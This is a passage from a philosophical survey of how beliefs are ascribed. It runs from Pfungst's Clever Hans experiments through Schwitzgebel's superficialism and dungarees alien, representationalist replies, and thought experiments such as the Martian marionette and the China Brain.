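In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans, which he had taught for four years much as one would teach a schoolchild. Hans answered questions mainly by tapping his right forefoot. His admirers believed that he could add, read, tell the date and pick out the discordant note in a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. A committee that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo looked for tricks, found none, and also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Some of its members knew that Hans had answered other people correctly while von Osten was away.

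The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst reasoned in *Clever Hans* that if Hans could read a number, he would tap it correctly even when nobody present knew it. Pfungst therefore alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not. Because the trials alternated, tiredness or a strange environment would have affected both kinds, so neither could easily explain the failures.

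| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among several | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the additions, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could have known the sum. Hans seemed to do better on one occasion, when he gave the right weekday for four dates out of fourteen although the questioner did not know the answers. But his groom, who did know them, was standing nearby. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, whose weekdays the groom could not work out either, Hans stopped answering correctly.

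Pfungst next tested how the questioner's knowledge reached the horse. He fitted Hans with large blinders and asked him to tap particular numbers. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner, but only 6 per cent of the time, or two out of 35, when he certainly could not. Popular accounts sometimes confuse these results with the earlier ones. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 6 per cent as the score when von Osten did not know the answer.

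Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the signal by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked anything.

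The same movements explained details that had impressed Hans's admirers. Hans tapped faster the further the questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number. Hans therefore tapped faster for large numbers, as though he knew he had a long way to go. Sometimes the questioner's head moved slightly late, when Hans's hoof was already on its way down, and Hans seemed about to tap once too often and then to think better of it.

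Pfungst still credited Hans with seeing small movements much better than the average person does, attending to them intensely, and remembering which of his own movements went with each of a few that he saw. He also thought that a desire for food was all that drove Hans's performance. Hans had shown no power of thought, but Pfungst did not generalise from this to all horses, because Hans had spent his life largely shut up alone and was a poor guide to what horses could learn under better conditions. Pfungst also rejected any return to Descartes's view that animals are machines.

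### Ways to revise an ascription

The discovery of the signal changed what people could ascribe to Hans. They had supposed that he believed the answer was seven. More plausibly, he expected a carrot if he stopped tapping when the questioner's head went up. Both ascriptions explain why he tapped seven times for a questioner who knew the answer, but only the expectation about the head explains why he tapped fourteen times for Pfungst. Even this may ascribe too much, since Pfungst described only associations between movements Hans saw and movements Hans made.

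Further evidence can leave the content of an attitude unchanged but show that the creature acts on it in fewer circumstances than people had assumed. Hans responded accurately to the head signal from up to three and a half metres away, and not at all from beyond four and a half. Raising the head stopped him, but moving it sideways had no effect. Fabre similarly narrowed his view of the wasp, holding that her instincts worked perfectly in natural conditions but failed in the artificial ones that an experimenter creates. Someone could agree with this and still say that she acts for the sake of her young when nobody is interfering.

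At other times the evidence leaves an ascription on the borderline. A small child may learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what a doctor is. Robert Stalnaker suggests that at some stage she half believes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, she can rule out some but not all of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor. Perhaps she knows that he doesn't drive a bus, but she can't tell a doctor from a nurse. As she learns more, she rules out more possibilities, and there may be no particular day when she starts to believe it.

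A borderline case can also arise when parts of a person's behaviour conflict. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative or close friend. Yet they may keep living with the supposed impostor and make little effort to find the missing person. Some philosophers think they believe what they say, some think they don't, and some place them in between.

For such cases, Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, recommends describing the person's dispositions in finer detail rather than ascribing or denying the belief. He thinks dispositionalists can deal with these cases and representationalists cannot. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his attempt to revive dispositionalism fails. A representationalist could still ask whether someone with Capgras delusion has an inner representation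 with the right content that only some mental processes can use. For a dispositionalist, once we know everything the person would do, think and feel, there is nothing left to discover about whether they have the belief.

Finally, the evidence may require us to withdraw an ascription altogether, as Pfungst did with Hans's arithmetic. This doesn't mean we must withdraw all the others. Pfungst still explained Hans's answers by what Hans saw and his desire for food. Wooldridge's readers went further when they took the wasp's repeated visits to show that she was a mere mechanism.

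### Testing a belief and a desire together

Deciding which of these revisions to make is difficult, because an act never tests one belief in isolation. The woman in the earlier example takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she leaves it at home, her neighbour could conclude that she doesn't expect rain, or that she doesn't mind getting wet. Chisholm's objection to behaviourism relied on the fact that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, which also causes trouble for anyone who treats behaviour merely as evidence of them.

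Suppose the woman thinks that the probability of rain is *p*. Getting wet would cost her *w*, in whatever units measure how much she minds, and carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs her 2. Assume that the umbrella would keep her completely dry. If she weighs the costs sensibly, she takes it whenever

*p* × *w* > 2

If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.3 and rates the harm of getting wet at 10, the product is 3 and she takes the umbrella. The product is also 3 if she thinks the probability is 0.6 and rates the harm at 5. No matter how often her neighbour sees her take an umbrella in these conditions, he cannot tell whether she thinks rain is unlikely but strongly dislikes getting wet, or thinks it is probable and minds getting wet less.

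He can find out by observing something that depends on her view of the weather but not on how much she minds getting wet. A common method in decision theory is to offer a bet. If a ticket pays £1 when it rains and nothing otherwise, she should be willing to pay up to 30p for it if she puts the probability of rain at 0.3, and up to 60p if she puts it at 0.6. If the neighbour offers the ticket at 45p, she should buy it only in the second case. This test also relies on assumptions, since she may dislike gambling or suspect that he is selling the ticket because he has seen a better forecast.

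Her washing provides a more natural test. If she hurries to take it in and then walks off without an umbrella, she probably expects rain and doesn't mind getting wet. To test the desire, the neighbour can wait until it is pouring, when there is no doubt about what she believes. If she still leaves the umbrella behind, her desire is more likely to be the explanation. She might have lost the umbrella, so he should offer her one and see whether she refuses it.

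Each of these observations depends on other attitudes, such as her wish for dry clothes, so the neighbour has to find a set of beliefs and desires that together make sense of everything he sees. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes Lewis's extreme version of this task, in which we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out together what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter has a harder task because she has only behaviour to go on. Varied observations rule out more combinations of beliefs and desires, though more than one may remain.

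Hans's defenders used this freedom. When he gave a wrong answer to an easy question, they put it down to stubbornness, which let them keep the belief and revise the desire. They also said that he could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for that person and amused himself by answering wrongly. This explanation predicts the result of Pfungst's alternating trials, in which Hans succeeded when the questioner knew the answer and failed when the questioner did not. Those trials alone therefore could not distinguish a horse that knew no arithmetic from one that knew it but deliberately gave wrong answers to questioners he did not respect.

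Pfungst's other experiments could test whether Hans knew arithmetic but punished questioners for their ignorance. Pfungst knew that 3 and 4 make 7, yet Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst stayed bent forward. The questioners in the blinder tests also knew which number they had asked for, but Hans failed when he could not see them. To keep believing that Hans could do arithmetic, one would have to suppose that he also despised questioners he could not see. But he tried hard to see them, which makes much more sense if he needed to see when to stop.

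### Believing something and accepting it for a purpose

Even when the neighbour knows what someone wants, that person may be acting on an assumption she doesn't believe, or choosing not to act on something she does believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means taking it for granted in a particular practical context. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not accept that it is until she has tested it, because a fall would be serious and checking ladders is a good general policy.

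An observer who only saw her test the ladder might conclude that she doubted it. To find out whether she did, he would have to see how she treats it when less is at stake. If she stands a tin of paint on it without checking, or tells a friend that it is sound, he has reason to think she believed it was stable all along.

A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she is defending him, although the evidence leads her to believe he is guilty. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, contrasts what the lawyer accepts in the courtroom with what she accepts at brunch with her friends. On most accounts, belief does not vary between settings like this. It would be very odd to believe only on Tuesdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. People can also choose what to accept for practical or moral reasons, whereas their beliefs normally respond to evidence whether they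 like it or not. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* disputes part of this contrast and counts acceptance as a species of belief. But an observer would still have to find out whether the lawyer assumes her client's innocence only in court.

The observer therefore has to vary the stakes, the audience and the purpose. Watching the lawyer in court for a hundred days would add little to what the first day showed, just as the coffee drinker's twenty identical mornings added little. One conversation in which she had nothing to gain from defending her client could show much more.

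The ladder example also casts doubt on the inference that people drew from the wasp. A careful person may make it a rule to test a ladder whenever it is moved, even if she is sure it is sound. If someone kept moving it, she would keep testing it, and this would not show that she had learned nothing from the earlier tests. Nobody has shown that wasps accept things in this sense, which on Soter's account involves a conscious choice. But if a person can keep checking something she already believes, repeated checking alone cannot show that a wasp has no information about her burrow.

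### When repeated patching makes an ascription empty

Someone determined to keep an ascription can nearly always do so by revising an ascribed belief or desire, or an assumption about the context. But each revision makes the explanation more complicated, and by the tests that Lederman and Mahowald propose, this is justified only if the revision leads to new predictions that turn out to be right. A revision that only excuses a past failure doesn't meet that standard.

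Von Osten made one patch to his theory that could have been justified. He found that he did not need to ask his questions aloud, and concluded that Hans could hear them when he only thought them. He then predicted that Hans would fail if something blocked the sound. In his own demonstrations, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten closed his mouth and nose or put muffs over the horse's ears, and all 28 right when von Osten thought the sound could get through. Pfungst repeated the tests and got some correct answers when Hans was supposedly unable to hear. He did just as well when he did not even think the question. Because von Osten's theory made definite predictions, Pfungst could show that it was wrong.

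The appeal to stubbornness was different, because Hans's defenders could recognise his stubbornness only by his wrong answers. They also sometimes decided afterwards that an answer that had seemed wrong was right. If correct answers are treated as evidence of knowledge, and wrong answers as evidence of a bad mood or a mistake by the questioner, then no answer Hans taps can count against his knowledge. By the odds rule, his correct answers then cannot count for it either.

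Moods can still be a good explanation for mistakes. A tired child gets sums wrong that she could do in the morning, but her parents can see that she is tired before she starts and can predict that she will do better after a night's sleep. Stubbornness could explain Hans's results only if it came and went between trials, depending on whether the questioner knew the answer. His defenders would then have needed some sign of it other than his mistakes.

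People who deny that an animal has attitudes can make empty patches too. Fabre dismissed the wasps that saw through his trick as exceptional tribes. In 2007 Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the *Sphex* story to illustrate rigid behaviour. They acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had questioned it, but added that the general idea was clear enough even if the example failed. That may be fair for an illustration, but not for evidence about wasps. Someone who treats every flexible response as a more complicated instinct is protecting the denial just as von Osten's friends protected the claim that his horse could do arithmetic. A theory of fixed routines would have more content if it predicted, for instance, which of Brockmann's 31 wasps would go back into the burrow all fifteen times.

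## An alien whose insides are unknown

Pfungst found out what Hans could and couldn't do without ever looking inside him. Suppose someone tested another creature so thoroughly that they knew everything it would do, think and feel in any circumstances, but nothing about its inner workings. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks they would have nothing left to discover about what it believes, and he uses an alien to explain why.

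In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines a science-fiction alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees while snooping on our internet. It recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language. The exclamation consists of a noun it regularly uses around plaid dungarees, an adjective it regularly uses around things it finds ugly, and a linking word like "is". The alien wouldn't buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and would think less of anyone who chose to wear them. Its feelings and inferences also match those of a human who finds the dungarees hideous, but its architecture is as different from ours as it could be while still supporting all this. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

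Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism about belief. It holds that whether a creature believes something depends entirely on facts at the "surface", though philosophers can differ on what the surface includes. Behaviourists include only behaviour, and interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson add the creature's surroundings. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience and what he calls cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to enter further mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion. Brain states and low-level architecture lie below the surface.

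For a superficialist, believing something is having certain dispositions, not just being in a state that always accompanies them. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she enjoys parties, but any creature with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in its head. The dispositions that make up a belief hold only when other things are equal, so someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous may keep quiet when a sensitive friend shows off a new pair. She may even wear a pair herself to put off an unwanted suitor, and her readiness to do so is part of having the belief.

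Schwitzgebel defends ignoring deep architecture on three grounds: our intuitions about particular cases, our reasons for talking about beliefs, and the needs of science.

### The alien's opposite

Besides the alien, the intuitive defence uses the case of a being whose low-level architecture is as similar to ours as possible, but which has none of the dispositions of someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. It doesn't avoid buying them, think worse of people who wear them, or agree with friends who call them ugly. It isn't playing a part, and nothing is suppressing its reactions. Schwitzgebel thinks we would say that this being doesn't find the dungarees hideous.

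Schwitzgebel gave a more detailed example in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). A twenty-second-century brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's head that translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall", stored wherever beliefs are supposed to be. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the true figure. Schwitzgebel concludes that she doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall, despite the scanner's finding.

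Representationalists can agree about Andi, because most of them require a representation to have the right use as well as the right content, and hers has no use. Schwitzgebel therefore proposes a test for any theory that defines belief by inner structure. He would take the cases in which the theory allows structure and dispositions to diverge most, and ask whether it is more useful to classify them by structure or by dispositions. He bets that dispositions will usually give the more useful classification.

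According to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, the representationalist Eric Mandelbaum holds that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it, even though you immediately reject it as absurd. On his view, your mind has stored the representation, which starts to influence your thinking, and you also believe that dogs are not made of paper.

Few people would describe themselves this way, but Mandelbaum doesn't test a theory by everyday judgements. In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), he and Jake Quilty-Dunn admit that any scientifically respectable representationalism will often conflict with our intuitions about who believes what. They think everyday ascriptions may be superficial even if belief itself is not. The history of polio gives this reply some support, since asking people how they used the word "polio" would not have revealed the virus.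 Intuitions about the alien show how we tend to use the word "believe", but someone who thinks belief has a hidden nature can accept that we would sometimes use it wrongly.

### Schmelief and lululieving

Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence is independent of how we actually use the word "believe". Suppose we said that only creatures with our deep architecture have beliefs, and that creatures with the same dispositions but different insides have "schmeliefs". If your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and your friend Jordan schmelieves it, you would want to know the same things about both, such as whether they would like a pair for their birthday and what they privately think of someone who wears them. You would therefore want a word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". You would also use it for new acquaintances, since you wouldn't know what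 was inside them. He expects that we would soon use "lululieve" for most purposes, and concludes that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

Philosophers disagree about whether ascribing a belief, in the everyday sense, implies anything about inner workings. Krzysztof Posłajko argues that ordinary people think of beliefs as stored internal states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that everyday thinking about belief contains conflicting ideas. We say that people act as they do because of what they believe, but we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

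Whether "believe" should refer to surface patterns or to a particular inner architecture depends on what we want the word for. If Jordan began to lose his memory, his doctor might need to know that he schmelieves things, because a treatment that works on Trina's architecture might do nothing for his. With polio, the narrower word matters more for many purposes, since a vaccine against the virus won't protect anyone from other causes of the same symptoms. The invented words therefore show only that a word for surface patterns is more useful for choosing birthday presents and getting on with friends, which is close to what most people use "believe" for.

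Schwitzgebel accepts that discoveries about architecture could change his view. In a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he wrote that if scientists could identify the structure people have when they believe their daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day. He was more cautious in the comments on a 2022 post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, where he said that if Mandelbaum's account of the architecture turned out to be perfect, it would weaken the argument for superficialism but perhaps not destroy it.

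### What experiments show about human beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists already have good evidence of a representational architecture. They argue that a theory of belief should include whatever the best explanations of believers' behaviour require, and that these explanations require stored representations structured rather like sentences.

One of their main examples is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. The participants did a deliberately boring and pointless task, turning knobs 90 degrees at a time until each was back where it started. The experimenters then asked them to tell people waiting to take part that the study was fun. They paid some participants $20 for this lie and others $1, then asked everyone how much they had liked the task. Those paid $1 said they liked it more, the opposite of what one would expect if larger rewards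 made people like a task more.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by a conflict between beliefs. In 1959, $20 was a lot of money and a good enough reason to tell a small lie. People who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, but they believed they were good people. This conflict was unpleasant, and they escaped it by coming to believe the task had been fun, which meant they hadn't really lied. They weren't aware of doing this. In related experiments, people choose between two items they have ranked almost equally, and afterwards rank the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Even people with amnesia, who can't form new explicit memories, show this effect.

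A card-sorting experiment bears more directly on the form in which people hold their beliefs. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups have to pick out the same cards. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the second group represents the task using two negations, and has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before sorting the card. A dispositionalist could say that being disposed to sort slowly is part of believing that one has the second task, but this doesn't explain why the sorting is slow.

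In a third experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made it easier to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make it easier to respond to a 3. The participants seem to have unconsciously drawn the inference that the sentence allowed, and not the reverse.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a more general argument about causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to fetch an umbrella can't make anyone fetch one without some mental event, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But nobody has found a type of brain state that matches a particular belief, and if what underlies the disposition is a representation, the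 dispositionalist seems to have conceded the argument.

These findings vary in how much they support representationalism. The knob-turning result is good evidence that people's beliefs affect one another systematically, but the explanation would work just as well if the conflicting beliefs were not stored in anything like sentences. The card-sorting result is better evidence of the form in which people store information, but it concerns an instruction they keep in mind for a few minutes, and they may not store what they know about umbrellas in the same way.

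### Human believers and believers in general

Schwitzgebel has no objection to research on human cognitive architecture, which he says gives us a cognitive science of humans, or perhaps of mammals. But he argues that an account of belief in general, including the beliefs that aliens might have, shouldn't depend on the details of that architecture. Even if psychologists found a switch marked "E" in every extravert's head, he says, having the switch would not be part of what it means to be extraverted. Similarly, if they found a stored representation behind every human belief, a dispositionalist could accept this without defining belief by it.

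This is a good answer to anyone who infers from human experiments that the dungarees alien has no beliefs. Opening one calculator and finding silicon chips doesn't show that a calculator with relays can't add. But the answer doesn't settle what human beliefs are. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that if representations explain the central features of belief, we can't treat those representations as separate from what belief is. They would also resist the comparison with extraversion. They agree that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that he will pay off his credit card, but they think a fuller theory of such traits might have to identify the mental structures that produce the behaviour.

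Schwitzgebel also doubts that their architecture is right even for humans. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he describes Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on for ever. She can't have stored all these beliefs separately, so representationalists usually say that she stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But people can quickly derive many things they don't yet believe. If you know that a number is divisible by 3 only when the sum of its digits is, you can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. You probably didn't believe this until you did the sum.

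The core beliefs are also hard to identify. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring how quickly people answer. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than she confirms that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed is an imperfect guide, since remembering an old password may take longer than working out something new. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate the time it takes to retrieve a belief from the time it takes to understand the question. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that when Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, representationalists have to say exactly which of her many similar beliefs caused her to go to the fridge.

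A representationalist could avoid these problems by being less specific about what it takes to store a representation. Schwitzgebel thinks this leads to a dilemma. If any creature with the right dispositions counts as storing the right representation, the dungarees alien is a believer, but representationalism has become dispositionalism in different words. If storing a representation requires a particular kind of architecture, representationalists may have to deny that the alien believes anything, and they are also more likely to be wrong about humans. A representationalist could take a middle position, that representations can take many physical forms but must combine and interact in certain ways. The alien might then count as a believer, but we would have to look inside it to be sure.

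Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, suggests that the two sides are describing different things. About 60 per cent of people see the dress in a well-known photograph as white and gold, while about 30 per cent see it as blue and black. Curry takes such cases to show that the colours we perceive are not just physical properties of surfaces, though physicists can still study how surfaces reflect light. Similarly, Curry distinguishes the beliefs we ascribe in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. The alien could have beliefs in the everyday sense without having those inner states. Schwitzgebel has objected to using the word "belief" for both, because people would misunderstand each other. As another alternative, Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, propose treating belief ascriptions as useful models of a person's unconscious dispositions.

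### A believer made of balsa wood

The alien has an internal architecture, though a strange one. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists and interpretationists are committed to ascribing beliefs even to some beings without one. On their views, a being made of solid balsa wood, with no parts or mechanism inside, believes that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act outwardly just like a person with that belief.

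Schwitzgebel's own view has a similar consequence if the aliens also have experiences. In his 2012 paper, he describes the BetaHydrians, aliens who readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when they succeed. He suggests that they would value molybdenum more than gold even if they turned out to be made of solid balsa wood.

No such being could exist in our world. If it sneered at someone's dungarees on Friday because it remembered them from the advertisement it saw on Monday, something about it must have changed on Monday, and uniform wood cannot keep a record of what it has seen. Schwitzgebel thinks this doesn't matter, because superficialism is a claim about what belief is, and such a claim should hold in every case we can coherently describe. In the same way, the definition of "widow" covers a woman whose husband died at nine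 hundred, even though nobody lives that long.

But the lack of any inner mechanism may be highly relevant to whether something is a believer, whereas a husband's age is irrelevant to whether his wife is a widow. For commonsense functionalists, the balsa-wood being only behaves like a believer, because it has no inner state that could fill the role of a belief. Jackson and Pettit's argument from successful prediction would mislead us here, because we would wrongly infer that something inside the wood was storing information.

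Lewis's method of defining all mental terms together offered behaviourists a way to describe dispositions without circularity, and Schwitzgebel suggests a similar method for removing cognitive terms from his own account. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) argues that behaviourists can use this solution if they let the definitions refer to the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever in a thing produces them. The balsa-wood being's dispositions have no causal bases, so a behaviourist who adopts this solution seems unable to count it as a believer.

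One can reject the balsa-wood believer and still accept the dungarees alien by requiring only that a believer's actions have some suitable inner cause, which need not resemble anything in a human head. Philosophers have proposed several weak requirements of this kind, mainly in response to the machine that looks up every answer in a table. The alien example is a good reason not to require that believers have a human architecture, but it doesn't show that they could have no architecture at all.

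### Whether belief needs consciousness

Schwitzgebel stipulates in his story that the dungarees alien feels revulsion. If it behaved the same but felt nothing, it would at most be one of his borderline believers. He has included experience in his account since *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). On this account, belief depends on what the believer would think and feel if the subject came up, so she doesn't have to be feeling anything at the time.

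Schwitzgebel supports this with further variations on the case. He thinks we would be much less willing to say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous if it recoiled from them but inwardly felt delight, or experienced nothing but the sound of a trumpet. If it felt revulsion but was paralysed, we would probably still ascribe the belief, because the paralysis would explain why it doesn't act. He expects people's intuitions to differ about an alien with no experience at all, so he relies more on the fact that we want to know what our friends silently think as well as what they will do.

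Interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists don't think an alien needs experience to have beliefs and desires. By Dennett's test of reliable prediction, for example, an alien without feelings would qualify as easily as one with them, because its behaviour would be just as predictable.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also give experience a smaller role, but for a different reason. They think that people acquire, use and change many of their beliefs unconsciously, as the participants who lied for $1 seem to have done. If all this can happen without consciousness, it is less plausible that beliefs consist partly of dispositions to have experiences. But everyone in these experiments was conscious, so the results are evidence that a person can revise a belief without noticing, not that a creature that never felt anything could have beliefs.

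Schwitzgebel's invented words also raise a problem for his view. Suppose that Jordan has all of Trina's outward dispositions but no experiences. We would still want a word for what they have in common, and that word would be more useful for deciding what to buy either of them. Schwitzgebel partly accepts this, saying that we often care more about behaviour than about inner life and that he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural superficialism. He has even proposed the term "belief*", with robots in mind, for belief without any commitment to consciousness.

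Including experience also makes it harder to ignore the alien's architecture in practice. An observer can see the alien recoil but can't see whether it feels revulsion. With other people, we can appeal to our own case and our shared ancestry, as Sober describes, but we share no ancestors with the alien. Some theorists think only living things can be conscious, and an observer who agreed would have to find out what the alien was made of before calling it a full believer. Schwitzgebel allows for this, since he says we care about architecture insofar as it supports the behaviour and experiences that matter to us. On his view, the alien's insides aren't part of what it is to have a belief, but they may be evidence of whether the alien has one.

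## A body controlled from Mars

Schwitzgebel's alien recoiled from the dungarees because of something that happened inside it, however strange. In the final chapter of *Sense and Content* (1983), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body whose insides contribute almost nothing to its behaviour. Byrne summarises the case in a note. The body is human but has no brain. A computer on Mars controls it, using a vast but finite list of conditionals about what a typical human with a given history would do in response to given stimulation. The computer can therefore make the body behave like a person in any circumstances. Peacocke concludes that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

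Jackson and Pettit use a simpler version in their defence of folk psychology. Their organism contains only a receiver, and a Martian sends it instructions. They conclude that the organism has no beliefs or desires of its own, because nothing in it fills the roles that everyday psychology assigns to them.

To see why the roles are empty, suppose the woman with the umbrella is a body of this kind. Her eyes send a picture of the sky to Mars. The Martian sees the clouds, decides the body should carry an umbrella and transmits commands to its muscles. The state of the body's receiver when the command arrives helps to cause the movement, as a belief about rain would. But this state only makes the fingers close. It would be the same if the Martian were testing the body's grip, and it would not lead to a different action if the woman "wanted" something else. Anything like remembering the clouds or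 weighing the nuisance of an umbrella happens on Mars.

The behaviour still expresses somebody's beliefs and desires. The Martian presumably believes that it will rain in the woman's street, so the neighbour was right that a belief about rain explained the umbrella. He was wrong about whose belief it was, and even more wrong about the desire. The Martian is in no danger of getting wet, and may instead want the neighbour to go on thinking that a person lives next door.

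Peacocke's version is different because nobody on Mars has to be thinking about the weather in her street. Whoever compiled the conditionals knew what people generally do when it is cloudy, and the computer applies the conditionals to her situation. The behaviour reflects that person's knowledge of human beings, but perhaps no one believes that it will rain this afternoon.

Ned Block makes a related point about a two-way radio in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If you talk over the radio to an intelligent person, sensible replies come out of the loudspeaker, but the radio only relays them and has no capacity to produce sensible replies itself.

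Some versions of the case replace the Martians with human scientists, which makes no difference to whether the body has beliefs. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe a smaller-scale case in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. A brain scientist inserts a probe that causes the crucial thought a person needs to announce a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers. The announcement is either a fluke or a sign of the scientist's intelligence rather than the person's, depending on why the scientist inserted the probe. Unlike the marionette, which has no beliefs of its own, this person may still have thousands.

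### A brain in another city

The marionette's thinking, if there is any, takes place on another planet, but "Where Am I?", the science fiction story that closes Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981), is a good reason not to blame the distance. Dennett is the story's hero, and the Pentagon wants him to recover a warhead stuck deep under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead gives off radiation that damages only brain tissue, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. His body then travels to Tulsa and starts digging.

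Anyone who watched the body working in the tunnel would rightly ascribe beliefs and desires to Dennett. He wants to reach the warhead and believes it is further down, so he digs. His brain stores what his eyes have seen and combines it with what he wants, just as it did when it was in his head, although the nerves between brain and body are now in effect very long.

Later in the story, scientists reveal that they have also built a computer copy of the brain, which receives the same signals and runs in step with it. A switch sets which one controls the body, and at first Dennett can't tell the difference. But the two eventually fall out of step, and the one without control is helpless while the body says and does things it never intended. It still has beliefs and desires, but the body's behaviour no longer expresses them. So the mind an observer learns about by watching a body may not be the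 body's original mind, even if the original still receives everything the body's senses pick up.

Block's China Brain removes the brain tissue as well. In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's retelling, engineers first build an android that behaves as a human does. Its brain is a computer running a program that copies a human brain neuron by neuron. They then move the computer outside the body and connect it by two-way radio. Finally, they replace the computer with the population of China. Each citizen does the job of one neuron, using a telephone that shows who is calling and a list of which numbers to dial when certain numbers ring. Signals from the android's senses start the calls, and the results go back by radio to its head and limbs.

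Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson admit this could never happen. China has too few people, the calls would take far too long, and the citizens would get bored and careless. Many philosophers still feel strongly that the system would have no mind, and if they are right, almost every form of functionalism is false. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think this feeling comes from the system's size. An intelligent being the size of a microbe travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might also conclude that nobody there was thinking.

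Some critics use the China Brain only to deny that the system feels anything, and grant that it has beliefs and desires. Others describe a version without the android, in which the citizens exchange calls that have no natural connection with clouds, umbrellas or anything else. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree that this system would have no mental life like ours, because they think a mind requires a connection to its surroundings.

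The China Brain also makes it harder to say what it means for beliefs to be "inside" the believer. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider Jane, a woman whose behaviour seems normal but is controlled by distant puppeteers. A behaviourist might credit her with a mind, but someone who requires the causes of behaviour to be mostly internal would not. If "internal" meant "under the skin", this requirement would also deny a mind to Dennett in Tulsa. "Internal" has to mean internal to the believer, and we can't tell where a believer ends just by looking at their body.

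### An operator with a mind of his own

The China Brain suggests that a body can have a mind even if other thinkers carry out the processing that controls it. It contains over a billion thinkers, but none of them decides what the android will do. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a clearer example by altering John Searle's story of the Chinese room. Tex, who reads only English, sits in a laboratory in Dallas with an enormous book of instructions. A robot sends him digital information from its eyes and ears. He looks it up in the book, follows the instructions and types a response that moves the robot. The book contains a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman.

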